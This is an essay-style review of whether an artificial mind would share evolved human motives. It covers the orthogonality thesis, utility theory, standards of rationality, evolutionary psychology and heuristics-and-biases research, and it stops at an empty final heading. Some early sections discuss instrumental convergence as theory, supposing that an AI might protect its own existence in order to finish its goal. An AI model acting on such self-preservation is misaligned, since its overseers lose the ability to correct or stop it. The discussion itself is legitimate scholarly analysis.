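# Evolved drives, emotion and rationality, and whether an artificial mind would have human-like motives

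## The argument and its terms

The most basic human wants have an obvious biological use. Hunger leads to eating, fear keeps people back from cliff edges, and parental love keeps children alive. Evolutionary biologists explain such wants by natural selection, because ancestors who had them left more descendants than those who lacked them. Engineers, by contrast, build or train an artificial mind, meaning a computer system that can reason and act across many kinds of problem. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have therefore asked whether such a mind would want what humans want, or want anything at all.

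One argument gives a negative answer to both questions. It runs like this:

1. Human values arise from biological drives.
2. Natural selection put those drives there.
3. A synthetic mind has no such history.
4. So it would lack human-like motives.
5. So it would have no reason to adopt an arbitrary utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that higher numbers stand for preferred outcomes).

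Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, accepts the first four steps almost as stated. He argues that value begins with a living thing's need to keep itself going, and that selection then builds mechanisms that steer the organism towards whatever helps it survive and reproduce. AI systems did not evolve this way, so he expects them to have no inherent urge to preserve themselves, dominate or compete. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, relies mostly on step 3. He thinks that before people fear a machine cleverer than humans, they should ask whether it evolved by natural selection.

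Steps 4 and 5 are easy to confuse, but a person can accept either one and deny the other. Step 4 is a prediction about what a synthetic mind would be like. Step 5 is a claim about whether such a mind could have grounds for adopting a goal that someone gives it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepts most of step 4 and denies step 5. He argues that an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring because it too would have evolved, whereas an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". But he thinks a machine could still have a goal, even if its only fundamental goal were to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. His orthogonality thesis is the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* also starts from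 the absence of a survival instinct, but concludes the reverse of step 5. It argues that if intelligence and survival are separate in a machine, its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

The opposite combination is less familiar but coherent. Bostrom allows that a faithful digital copy of a human brain might inherit the motives of the person it came from, in which case step 4 is false of it. If the copy were told to spend its existence counting sand, it would have no reason to agree and plenty of human reasons to refuse. The conclusion of step 5 would therefore hold for a mind with fully human motives.

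The brain copy also shows a gap between steps 3 and 4, because the copy never evolved but still has human motives. Step 4 follows only if natural selection is the only way a mind can get such motives, a premise that people making the argument usually leave unstated. The argument also shifts in strength, since Bostrom claims that an artificial mind *need not* have human-like motives, which is much weaker than claiming that it *would not*.

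The main positions on what an artificial mind would want meet the argument at different places.

| Position | Where it meets the argument |
|---|---|
| A mind that did not evolve wants nothing of its own | Defends step 4: no selection, so no drives |
| Almost any goal leads to self-preservation | Can grant step 4, but denies that a machine without a survival instinct would be indifferent to its own survival |
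| Training gives machines human-like motives | Attacks the move from step 3 to step 4: human text and human feedback are another source of such motives |
| Motives need a body that can fail | Defends step 4 on separate grounds: nothing is at stake for a system that does not have to keep itself alive |
| Competition among AI systems would create survival drives | Attacks step 3: machines could acquire a selection history of their own |
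| A mind without drives needs no reason to have a goal | Attacks step 5: a designer can build the goal in |

Evolutionary biology and psychology supply the evidence for steps 1 and 2. The long debate over whether emotions and mental shortcuts impair human choice or make it possible also bears on step 5. If choosing well depends on emotion, a mind without emotion might be bad at pursuing a goal it was given.

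### Drives, emotions and goals

A drive, such as hunger or fear, is a lasting internal push towards some kind of outcome that arises without reasoning. An emotion is more of an episode, in which an event changes the body, attention and readiness to act, usually with an accompanying feeling. Fear can be either, since the lasting tendency to avoid danger is a drive and fright at a sudden noise is an emotion. "Motive" is the broadest term, covering anything that moves an agent to act, including drives, desires and goals the agent has adopted.

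A heuristic is a mental shortcut that uses part of the available information to reach a quick judgement. Heylighen uses chess to illustrate why any agent would need heuristics. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns, a player who wanted to check every sequence would have to consider about $30^{60}$, or $4 \times 10^{88}$, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Players look at a few promising moves instead.

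An agent wants final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals as a means to something else. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Most people place some final value on staying alive. Bostrom points out that a designer could build an artificial agent that placed no such value on its own survival, but that the agent might still protect itself in order to finish its work. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of AI, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot avoids trucks on the way because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were smashed. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the general pattern in which agents with very different final goals come to share some of the same means.

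The word "drive" is ambiguous here. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro wrote of the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems, by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the term because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might sometimes resist. He observes that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, though most people have sound instrumental reasons to do it. In Bostrom's sense, the coffee robot has a motive for avoiding trucks but no drive to survive, so its behaviour is not evidence against step 4.

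### What a utility function is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday destination who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Any three numbers in descending order can represent this ranking, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. The ranking doesn't show whether the person likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam.

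Lotteries let us put numbers on this person's preferences. We offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that gives some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and vary the chance until they no longer mind which they get. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok has a value of 0.75, since $\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1 = 0.75$. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are with temperature, so values of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would describe the same person equally well.

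With numbers of this sort an agent can rank actions whose results are uncertain. The expected utility of an action $A$ is the utility of each possible outcome $o$, weighted by how probable the action makes it:

$$EU(A)=\sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10, staying dry with one 5, and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has an expected value of $0.4 \cdot 10 = 4$, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected value of 4.4 and taking it 4, so the walker should leave it at home. The better choice therefore depends on how far apart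 the values are as well as on their order.

The standard theory of rational choice comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944. They put four conditions on an agent's preferences. The agent can compare any two options (completeness). If it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A (transitivity). If it ranks B between A and C, it finds some lottery over A and C as good as B (continuity). Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options does not change which of them it prefers (independence). Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences meet all four conditions.

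These four conditions concern only how preferences fit together, so the preferences can be for anything. They need not be selfish, since a parent who would die to save a child can satisfy all four. The sand-counter can satisfy them too, by assigning a value of 0 to an uncounted beach, 0.5 to a half-counted one and 1 to a fully counted one. The theory therefore does not support the claim that a rational mind would reject a pointless goal, or the claim that it ought to accept one.

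It also makes the wording of step 5 look a little odd. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the preferences come first and a utility function describes them, so an agent does not "adopt" one. An engineer can instead write a scoring rule first and then build a system that chooses by it. Step 5 makes sense only if it concerns goals imposed in this way.

### Three standards of rationality

People who disagree about whether drives and emotions make choice irrational often use different tests of rationality. Hahn (2026), in *Human Rationality in Research*, describes these tests as standards that scholars developed gradually, from ancient logic through 17th-century probability theory to 20th-century work on agents with limited resources. Three of them matter most in the dispute about evolved motives: whether an agent's preferences are consistent with each other, whether its beliefs are accurate,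 and whether its choices achieve its goals.

Fear of flying shows how a person can be rational in one sense but not in others. A woman has to travel a thousand miles and wants above all to arrive alive. She believes that planes are more dangerous than cars, so she drives. Her choice is consistent with what she believes and wants, but her belief is badly wrong. According to USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?*, the US death rate in 2023 was 0.003 per 100 million passenger miles by air and 0.53 in cars and trucks, well over a hundred times higher. Her choice also fails by the standard of success because it raises her risk of dying, although she will almost certainly survive any single trip.

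The failure becomes visible when many people across a country make it. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, studied American travel after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Air passenger miles that October were 20% lower than in the previous October. In the last three months of the year, driving on rural interstate highways was 5.2% higher than a year earlier, compared with a rise of about 1% in the months before the attacks. Fatal crashes then exceeded their five-year baseline every month for a year. Gigerenzer put the extra deaths at about 1,600, six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. He stressed that this is an estimate, because a non-experimental study cannot rule out every other cause. But the extra driving and the extra deaths rose together and faded together after about twelve months, so coincidence seems unlikely.

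After the Madrid bombings of 2004, Spaniards avoided trains for about two months but did not switch to driving. Road traffic and fatal accidents both fell, and Gigerenzer found no further deaths from the avoidance. Similar avoidance led to many deaths in one country and apparently none in Spain, so whether a fearful response succeeds depends on the surroundings as much as on the fear.

Another traveller knows the accident figures but finds flying so horrible that he gladly accepts a small extra risk to avoid it, so he drives too. His preferences are consistent, his beliefs are accurate, and he gets what he wants, including a journey without terror. Anyone who still calls him irrational is objecting to his ends, which the three tests don't cover.

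A last traveller prefers the train to the car for comfort, the car to the plane out of fear, and the plane to the train for speed. His beliefs may be faultless, but his preferences are circular, which violates the transitivity condition. The standard objection is that someone could exploit him. If he holds a train ticket, he will pay a little to swap it for the plane, then pay again to swap the plane for the car and the car for the train, ending up where he began with less money. In practice, hardly anyone offers such trades, and he still reaches his destinations.

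The philosopher Edward Stein gave the name "Standard Picture" to the view that rationality is nothing more than consistency. On that view, which *Inquiry under bounds* argues against, the circle makes the man plainly irrational. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, reply that there is little evidence that inconsistencies do people much harm, or that people fail to learn to avoid the harmful ones. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern never offered their conditions as a universal rule for how individuals should decide. Psychologists read the conditions that way later, when they began to catalogue human error.

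All of this applies to machines too. Hahn rejects the common intuition that rationality is cold calculation, which would make a computer rational by definition. Researchers have to test whether an AI system's outputs contradict each other and whether the options it proposes serve a stated end.

### How a language model is made

Most current disputes about machine motives concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, a large network of adjustable numbers receives billions of passages written by people and learns to predict how each continues. After every prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. The network learns grammar and facts this way, and also much about how people argue and what they approve of. In *Foundations of Rationality*, Chater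 (2025) describes its ability to reason as a by-product of this training on text. In post-training, developers turn the predictor into an assistant. People compare or rate its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they favour. Some developers also give it a written set of principles, and many reward it for completing tasks with checkable results, such as writing working computer code.

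Neither stage involves an organism that has to survive and reproduce, so step 3 looks true of a language model. But the text came from people who did evolve, and it is full of their fears, ambitions and moral opinions. Heylighen grants that models absorb human values from it, but he calls these "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values" because they don't come from a need to stay alive.

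## How natural selection produced human motives

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument trace human values to drives that natural selection built. People want food, sex, the respect of their neighbours and someone to talk to. Hardly anyone wants fitness itself, meaning expected success in passing on their genes, even though selection favours traits that increase it. Many people, for example, take care to have no more than two children.

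Biologists explain why an animal does something in two ways. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that produces the behaviour now, and an ultimate explanation describes the selection history that produced that mechanism. For example, the proximate explanation for why a mother gets up at night to feed her baby is that she loves the child and its crying distresses her. The ultimate explanation is that ancestors who ignored crying babies left fewer descendants. Both can be true, and the ultimate explanation doesn't imply that she is secretly calculating how to spread her genes or that her love is less real.

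### The taste for sugar

For most of human history, sugar came mainly from ripe fruit and honey, and people often got too few calories. They differed slightly in how much they enjoyed sweet things, partly because of their genes. Those who enjoyed sweetness more went to more trouble to find it, ate better and on average raised more children, who tended to share the taste. Over many generations, the taste for sweetness spread to almost everyone. This process didn't require anyone to know that sugar provides energy or to care about having descendants.

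Natural selection left people with a liking for certain tastes. Receptors on the tongue respond to sugar, and the brain makes the experience pleasant. The same receptors respond to saccharin, which supplies no energy, and people happily put it in their coffee. Read the Sequences' *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* uses the example of ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than any food in the ancestral environment. People still enjoy it when the extra calories harm them.

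The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides helped found evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a set of mechanisms that natural selection built to solve problems our ancestors faced. They describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", a line quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. If taste tracked fitness, according to the wiki, people who ate too many calories and too few other nutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

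This contrast is more than a matter of wording. A chess program also only executes instructions, but it plays to win, and a good one will find a strong move in a position that no player has ever reached. The liking for sugar stays the same even when the conditions that made it useful have gone.

Fitness would be hard for an animal to aim at. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as a property of a design, namely the average number of offspring that animals with that design would produce. A man with superb eyesight may drown before he has children, but his death is almost no evidence about whether good eyesight is worth having. An animal lives only once, so it can't observe the average, though it can taste that a fruit is sweet.

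Other basic wants have similar explanations. Sex feels good, and before contraception people who sought it usually had children. High rank brought first access to scarce food, and Heylighen traces the human pursuit of wealth and power to the same competition that produces pecking orders in other social animals. People who disliked being alone stayed near others who could help them against predators and hunger.

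Tooby and Cosmides (2008), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, stress that selection favors survival only so far as it helps pass on genes, and that animals often spread their genes better by risking their lives for offspring or other relatives. Selection should therefore produce a strong fear of death that some other motives can overcome, as when a parent runs into a burning house to save a child.

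### Emotions as coordinating programs

An animal's many wants and abilities also interfere with one another. It can't sleep and run from a lion at the same time, for example. Tooby and Cosmides describe the mind as a set of specialised programs for such things as finding food, choosing mates and recognising faces. By "program" they mean any organised way of turning information into behaviour, whether emotional or calculating. They propose that an emotion is a higher-level program that turns some of the others off, turns others on and adjusts the rest to suit one recurring kind of situation.

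Their main example is a person walking alone at night who notices signs that something may be stalking her. Her hearing seems to sharpen, and she picks out creaks and rustles that she would normally ignore. She needs less evidence before she reacts, so she will catch more real threats but also have more false alarms. Hunger and pain fade, and so does any interest in practising a new skill or charming a possible mate. She recalls practical things, such as the location of a tree she once climbed. A familiar path now seems dangerous, and she sees a hall closet as a place to hide.

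Blood also leaves her digestive tract, her adrenalin rises, and her heart speeds up or slows down depending on whether she needs to run or keep still. If a lion is stalking her, she watches its eyes, because whether it has seen her may determine whether she freezes or runs. If it attacks and she survives, the experience may reset her sensitivity to danger for the rest of her life, as happens in post-traumatic stress disorder.

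On this account, fear is the whole coordinated change, and the feeling is only one part of it. Tooby and Cosmides call an emotion a bet because it is the response that worked best on average for ancestors who met the same signs, though it may not work this time. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Emotions* lists five conditions under which selection would produce such a program: the situation recurred over many generations, had a reliable structure, gave recognisable signs, required several mental programs to work together, and made mistakes harmful. Encounters with predators at night meet all five. Electrical sockets are too recent to meet the first, which may be why few people are terrified of them.

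*Evolutionary explanations of emotions* applies the same reasoning more widely, matching types of fear to types of threat and the social emotions to the problems of trading favours. Tooby and Cosmides argue that sexual jealousy evolved as a preparation for combat because violence, or the threat of it, drove off rivals often enough in the past. Jealousy still prepares men to fight, although a man who attacks a rival today is likely to go to prison.

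### Internal stand-ins for selection

The psychologist Donald Campbell called mechanisms of this kind vicarious selectors, because they act inside the animal in place of natural selection, rejecting a harmful action before it kills the animal. Heylighen, who builds his theory of value on Campbell's idea, gives the example of a poisonous berry that tastes bitter. Without a sense of taste, animals that ate the berries would die, and selection would slowly favour those that happened to avoid them. An animal that finds bitterness unpleasant spits the berry out and lives.

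Campbell thought that selectors come in layers, with later ones standing in for earlier ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn that is already hurting it, but an animal that can see a thorn bush and imagine walking into it can avoid the bush without feeling pain. Sight and imagination stand in for pain, which stands in for injury and death. Heylighen extends the series down to the membrane of a single cell, which admits food molecules and keeps toxins out.

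An internal selector that stands in for natural selection, such as a taste for sweetness, will occasionally lead an animal to eat fruit that is sweet but poisonous. Natural selection removes animals whose selectors mislead them systematically, so over time the selectors become more numerous and correct one another. Heylighen adds that they never combine into a single utility function, because each deals with its own part of the problem on its own timescale.

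### Why the best reward is usually not fitness

Campbell's idea leaves open how far a good stand-in should resemble fitness itself. Computer scientists can put the question exactly by using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a number called reward. In an animal, the corresponding quantity would be an inborn signal such as the pleasure of eating. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defined the best such signal as the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness over its lifetime:

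$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in R}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),\,e\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $A$ is a learner, and $r$ is one of the set $R$ of reward rules that its construction allows. The learner is born into an environment $e$, which varies according to the distribution $P$. Its life there, guided by $r$, produces a history $h$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. The two $\mathbb{E}$ signs stand for averages over environments and over the different ways a life in each could go. To find $r^{*}$, one would let the learner live many lives under each rule in $R$, record its average fitness under each, and choose the rule with the highest average.

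One of the candidates in $R$ rewards the learner only for fitness, so the winner by definition can't do worse than that candidate. Singh and colleagues ran simulations to see whether the winner does better, and by how much.

In the first experiment, a learner moved around a six-by-six grid with a box in two of the corners. A closed box held food, which escaped unless the learner opened the box and ate on the next step. Fitness was the number of meals. The researchers tried 54,000 reward rules. When food was available throughout life, the best rule gave 0.7 points for having just eaten if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. It also gave 0.1 or 0.2 points for having a box half open while still hungry, and slightly less than zero for everything else. So the best rule rewarded the learner for opening boxes as well as for eating.

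This reward for opening boxes mattered most when food appeared only in the second half of life. Learners with the best rule spent the first half opening boxes, so they already knew how to move back and forth between them when the food arrived. Learners with the best rule based purely on fitness mostly stayed by one box and waited for it to close. Some rules made opening boxes so rewarding that learners did it constantly and neglected to eat.

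In the second simulation, a bird searched for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Each time it ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two. The bird couldn't see the worm until it stood on the same square. The researchers varied the reward for eating and the reward for doing something the bird had not done recently in that place, which amounts to a simple kind of curiosity.

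| Reward rule | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only (the same as fitness) | 1.086 |
| None, so the bird moved at random | 60.51 |
| Best mixture of eating and curiosity | 408.70 |

The simulated bird rewarded only for fitness did far worse than one given no reward at all. It planned as though what it could currently see was all it needed to know, so it expected food where it had already eaten and got stuck. The best mixture of rewards weighted curiosity almost seven times as heavily as eating.

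The size of that gap depends on the set-up. The researchers offered curiosity as one of only two ingredients, and they built a bird that couldn't remember which corridors it had just searched. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that such inner rewards make up for a learner's limitations. They cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that someone who fully understood cause and effect in the world would do best by caring only about the number of their descendants. Anyone who understands less does better by caring directly about things like food and sex. No human ancestor came close to that full understanding, so the general result probably applies to people, although the specific numbers do not.

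The model reduces everything to one number at each moment, which Heylighen thinks real organisms never do. But its main lesson doesn't depend on that, because a set of separate wants can differ from fitness just as a single reward can.

Singh and colleagues searched for good rewards themselves, whereas Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, had earlier used simulated evolution to find them. Their creatures wandered a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, explain that each creature had two small neural networks. One, whose weights stayed fixed from birth, scored how good the creature's present situation was. The other chose its movements and changed with experience. If the score rose after a move, the creature became more likely to repeat it. Offspring inherited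 the scoring network and the starting state of the movement network, with occasional mutations. Creatures that found food and avoided predators lived to reproduce, without anyone specifying what counted as success.

Populations that could both evolve and learn lasted longest before dying out. Those that could only learn came close behind, and those that could only evolve did much worse. Mitchell and Forrest also report that, among the genes affecting how creatures dealt with food, those for scoring food as good hardly varied in early generations, while those for movement varied a lot. Later the pattern reversed. By then the creatures were born with a habit of approaching food, so it mattered less whether they were also born liking it. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an inborn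 way to evaluate how its actions affect its fitness.

Ackley and Littman gave no statistical tests and left out many of their settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times, stopping every run at 2,000 steps. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted 1,075.5 steps on average, compared with 1,014.6 for learning alone, 836.9 for evolution alone, and 863.8 for creatures that moved at random. The three original conditions ranked in the same order as before, but adding evolution to learning increased average survival by only about 6%. The simulation is good evidence that selection can produce goals that then guide learning, but it provides little evidence that such goals make a large difference, at least in a world this simple.

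### Whether human values come from drives

All this makes it plausible that selection would produce creatures with drives, but it doesn't show that human values arise from those drives, as step 1 claims. The psychologist Clark Hull defended a strong version of that claim in the mid-20th century. He traced all behaviour to a few bodily needs, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. He thought that people and animals seek other things because they have learned to associate them with satisfying one of those needs.

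Experiments on curiosity contradicted this theory. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats sometimes explored a new space instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to do it. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Babies explore almost from birth, before they could have learned to associate it with food. The interest in exploring also persisted without food, whereas a learned association would have faded.

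Psychologists could keep the general idea by adding curiosity to the list of inborn drives, and the simulations suggest why selection might have favored it. But a theorist who adds a drive for every newly discovered motive can never be proved wrong. The claim needs independent evidence about which motives selection produced, and critics of evolutionary psychology say this evidence is often missing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists untestability and storytelling among the field's standard problems.

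The philosopher David Buller developed the criticism at length in *Adapting Minds* (2005). He accepts that human minds evolved, but he argues that nobody knows the problems our ancestors faced in enough detail to infer the mechanisms that solved them, as evolutionary psychologists try to do. Fossils and stone tools reveal little about how people courted or formed alliances a hundred thousand years ago. He also doubts that human psychology stopped evolving in the Stone Age.

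Jealousy was one of Buller's test cases. The psychologist David Buss and his colleagues predicted that men would mind a partner's sexual infidelity more than women do, because only men risk unknowingly raising a child who isn't biologically theirs. When researchers asked people whether they would be more upset by a partner's sexual infidelity or by a partner falling in love with someone else, more men than women chose sexual infidelity. Buller pointed out that in some countries, including Germany, most men chose the other answer. He suggested that both sexes react to whatever threatens the relationship, but differ in their beliefs about when sexual infidelity threatens it. Buss replied that the theory predicts a difference between the sexes, which also appeared in the German answers, not which answer most men will choose.

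In response to the broader complaint, evolutionary psychologists say that they draw hypotheses from the ancestral past and then test them on living people. They add that we can be nearly certain of some facts about that past, such as that predators killed people, infants needed years of care, and sugar was scarce. I find this reply convincing for simple appetites and fears, where newborns and other animals provide separate evidence. Babies prefer sweet liquids within days of birth, and rats are also born liking sweetness. I find the reply much less convincing for detailed claims about jealousy or mate choice. But even there, Buller's alternative assumes an evolved tendency to guard a relationship, so the dispute doesn't undermine the general form of step 2.

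Culture raises a different doubt. *An Introduction to The Evolution of Mind* counts gene–culture coevolution among the approaches that grew up alongside evolutionary psychology. Its supporters hold that people also inherit information from one another, and that this information evolves along with their genes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Boiling it removes the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness, but enough poison can remain to damage people's health over years. Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon avoid this by scraping, grating, washing and resting the root over several days. They are safe because they follow this custom, whose purpose they may not know, rather than stopping when the root no longer tastes bitter.

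Culture can also reverse an inborn dislike. Chilli peppers cause pain in the mouth, and Campbell would have counted that pain as a vicarious selector against eating them. Henrich observes that children in many societies still come to enjoy them after watching older people eat them with pleasure.

Reading was invented too recently for a brain mechanism for it to have evolved, but literate adults develop one by being taught. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people acquire imitation and the ability to understand other minds in much the same way. But she accepts that people inherit a genetic "starter kit", which includes a sociable temperament and a tendency to attend to faces and voices. Her theory therefore casts more doubt on inborn ways of thinking than on inborn motives.

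Evolutionary psychologists reply that people must already care about something to learn a culture. A child who didn't care about other people's approval would pick up few of their customs. That seems right, but it explains only why children adopt values from the people around them, not which values they adopt. The same wish for approval can make one child a pacifist and another a soldier. Step 1 is probably true if "arise from" means that drives are among the causes of every value, but the pacifist and the soldier are evidence against it if the phrase means that each value gets its content from a drive.

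Celibacy is the hardest case for the second reading. Couples who use contraception have fewer descendants but still satisfy the sex drive, just as saccharin satisfies the taste for sweetness. A monk who keeps a vow of celibacy gives up both sex and descendants. One reply is that other drives, such as the desire for status or for a place in a close community, outweigh the sex drive. This may be true of many monks, but it is hard to see what evidence could count against it without a separate measure of those drives.

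Another reply is that a celibate person can help relatives, who share many of the same genes, have more children. The anthropologist Ruth Mace and her colleagues reported in 2022 that in Tibetan villages in western China, men with a brother in a monastery had more children than other men and were wealthier. A family might therefore gain descendants by making one son a monk. However, parents usually made that decision while the boy was young, so the benefit could explain why families sent sons to monasteries but not why a grown monk values his vow. He learned to value it from his teachers, and he still does even though his training did not remove his sex drive.

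## Mental shortcuts: errors or good tools

Natural selection shaped how people judge and choose as well as what they want. People guessing which of two cities is bigger, or whether a rustle in the grass is a snake, rarely work through all the evidence. They use a heuristic, or mental shortcut, and have an answer within a second or two. Psychologists agree that people do this constantly, but have argued for fifty years about whether it makes them irrational.

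### Kahneman and Tversky's experiments

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky started a research programme on "heuristics and biases" in the early 1970s. They asked groups of people questions that logic or probability theory could settle, and looked for mistakes that mostly went in the same direction. Random mistakes might come from carelessness, but a shared mistake suggested that people were using the same shortcut.

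In one study, Kahneman and Tversky asked people whether R appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most people chose first, although R is more common in third place. Words that begin with R are easier to think of, and people seemed to judge how common something was by how easily they could think of examples. Kahneman and Tversky called this shortcut availability. It would also explain why people overestimate deaths from tornadoes, which get a lot of news coverage, and underestimate deaths from diabetes.

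In their best-known experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 of them. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the results given as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although it is the same programme as A. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university teachers and doctors.

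In 2020, during the Covid pandemic, researchers put the problem to people in 42 countries. According to the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset*, 66.2% chose the sure option when they read about lives saved and 36.5% when they read about deaths. The gap was smaller than in 1981 but still large.

One reply is that the two versions don't quite mean the same thing, because the description of programme A leaves out what happens to the other 400 people. The psychologist David Mandel reported in 2014 that most readers took this description to mean that *at least* 200 would be saved, and that the reversal disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200". But other researchers removed the ambiguity and still found a reversal. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes the effect as reliable and reported in hundreds of papers. Ambiguous wording may explain some of the effect, but probably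 not all of it.

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each further unit matters less than the one before. The difference between winning $10 and winning $20 feels bigger than the difference between $110 and $120, and losses work the same way. The wording affects whether readers take everyone dying or everyone living as the starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that feelings grow with the square root of the number of lives saved or lost. Saving 200 people feels 58% as good as saving 600, so it beats a 33% chance of saving 600. Losing 400 people feels 82% as bad as losing 600, so it is worse than a 67% chance of losing 600.

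Loss aversion, a separate part of their theory, means that losing a sum of money hurts more than winning the same sum pleases. It would explain why people turn down a coin toss in which they could win or lose $100. In *Deciding for Future Selves Reduces Loss Aversion* (Cheng and He, 2017), 277 Chinese students made 20 choices between a sure 10 yuan and a lottery that paid either 18 yuan or 1. The chance of winning 18 rose from 5% to 100% over the 20 choices. Students who could play without giving anything up took the sure 10 yuan 12.6 times on average. Students who already had the 10 yuan and would have to give it up to play kept it 14.4 times.

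That difference disappeared among students who were choosing for their future selves. Cheng and He think this is because people feel less strongly about future losses. Their explanation fits a report that two patients with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, showed little loss aversion. Other psychologists doubt that losses generally weigh more than gains. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) cites a review by David Gal and Derek Rucker that found no such general tendency. Loss aversion seems to appear only in some situations, so it is weaker evidence of a fixed human error than the disease problem is.

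### Why inconsistency counts against someone

The traveller with circular preferences could lose money by paying for one swap after another. If someone's preferences depend on wording, a trader needs only two options to exploit her. Suppose Ann has a ticket that gives her a one-third chance of $600, and the trader has one worth $200 for certain. When he describes both tickets as winnings, she prefers the sure $200 and pays him $1 to swap. He then points out that she could have had $600, so her new ticket means a certain loss of $400, while the old one gives her a chance of losing nothing. She pays another dollar to swap back. After ten rounds, she has her original ticket and $20 less.

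Philosophers call this a money pump. The argument is forceful because Ann wants more money rather than less, so she has done badly by her own standards. The trader doesn't have to criticise her taste for safety or her taste for risk, and nobody could defend her by saying that she simply values different things.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, however, based their doubts about such harm on a large literature search. According to Gigerenzer, none of the more than 100 studies of circular preferences it covered showed that a person could be exploited repeatedly. In over 1,000 studies of preference reversals, the reversals and their costs largely disappeared once someone traded against the participants or the participants saw what they were losing. Gigerenzer admits that failing to find costs is not evidence that there are none.

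Tversky and Kahneman had in fact found a cost that required no trader. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people took the sure gain in the first decision and the gamble in the second, and 73% did both. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined amounts, all of them picked the better pair. A similar experiment with real payments produced a similar pattern.

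This result is harder to dismiss than the example of Ann's imaginary trader, because people often make several financial decisions at once without considering their combined effect. But the experimenters designed the two decisions to lead people into a mistake, and the experiment doesn't show how often everyday decisions lead to similar mistakes.

### Monkeys that trade

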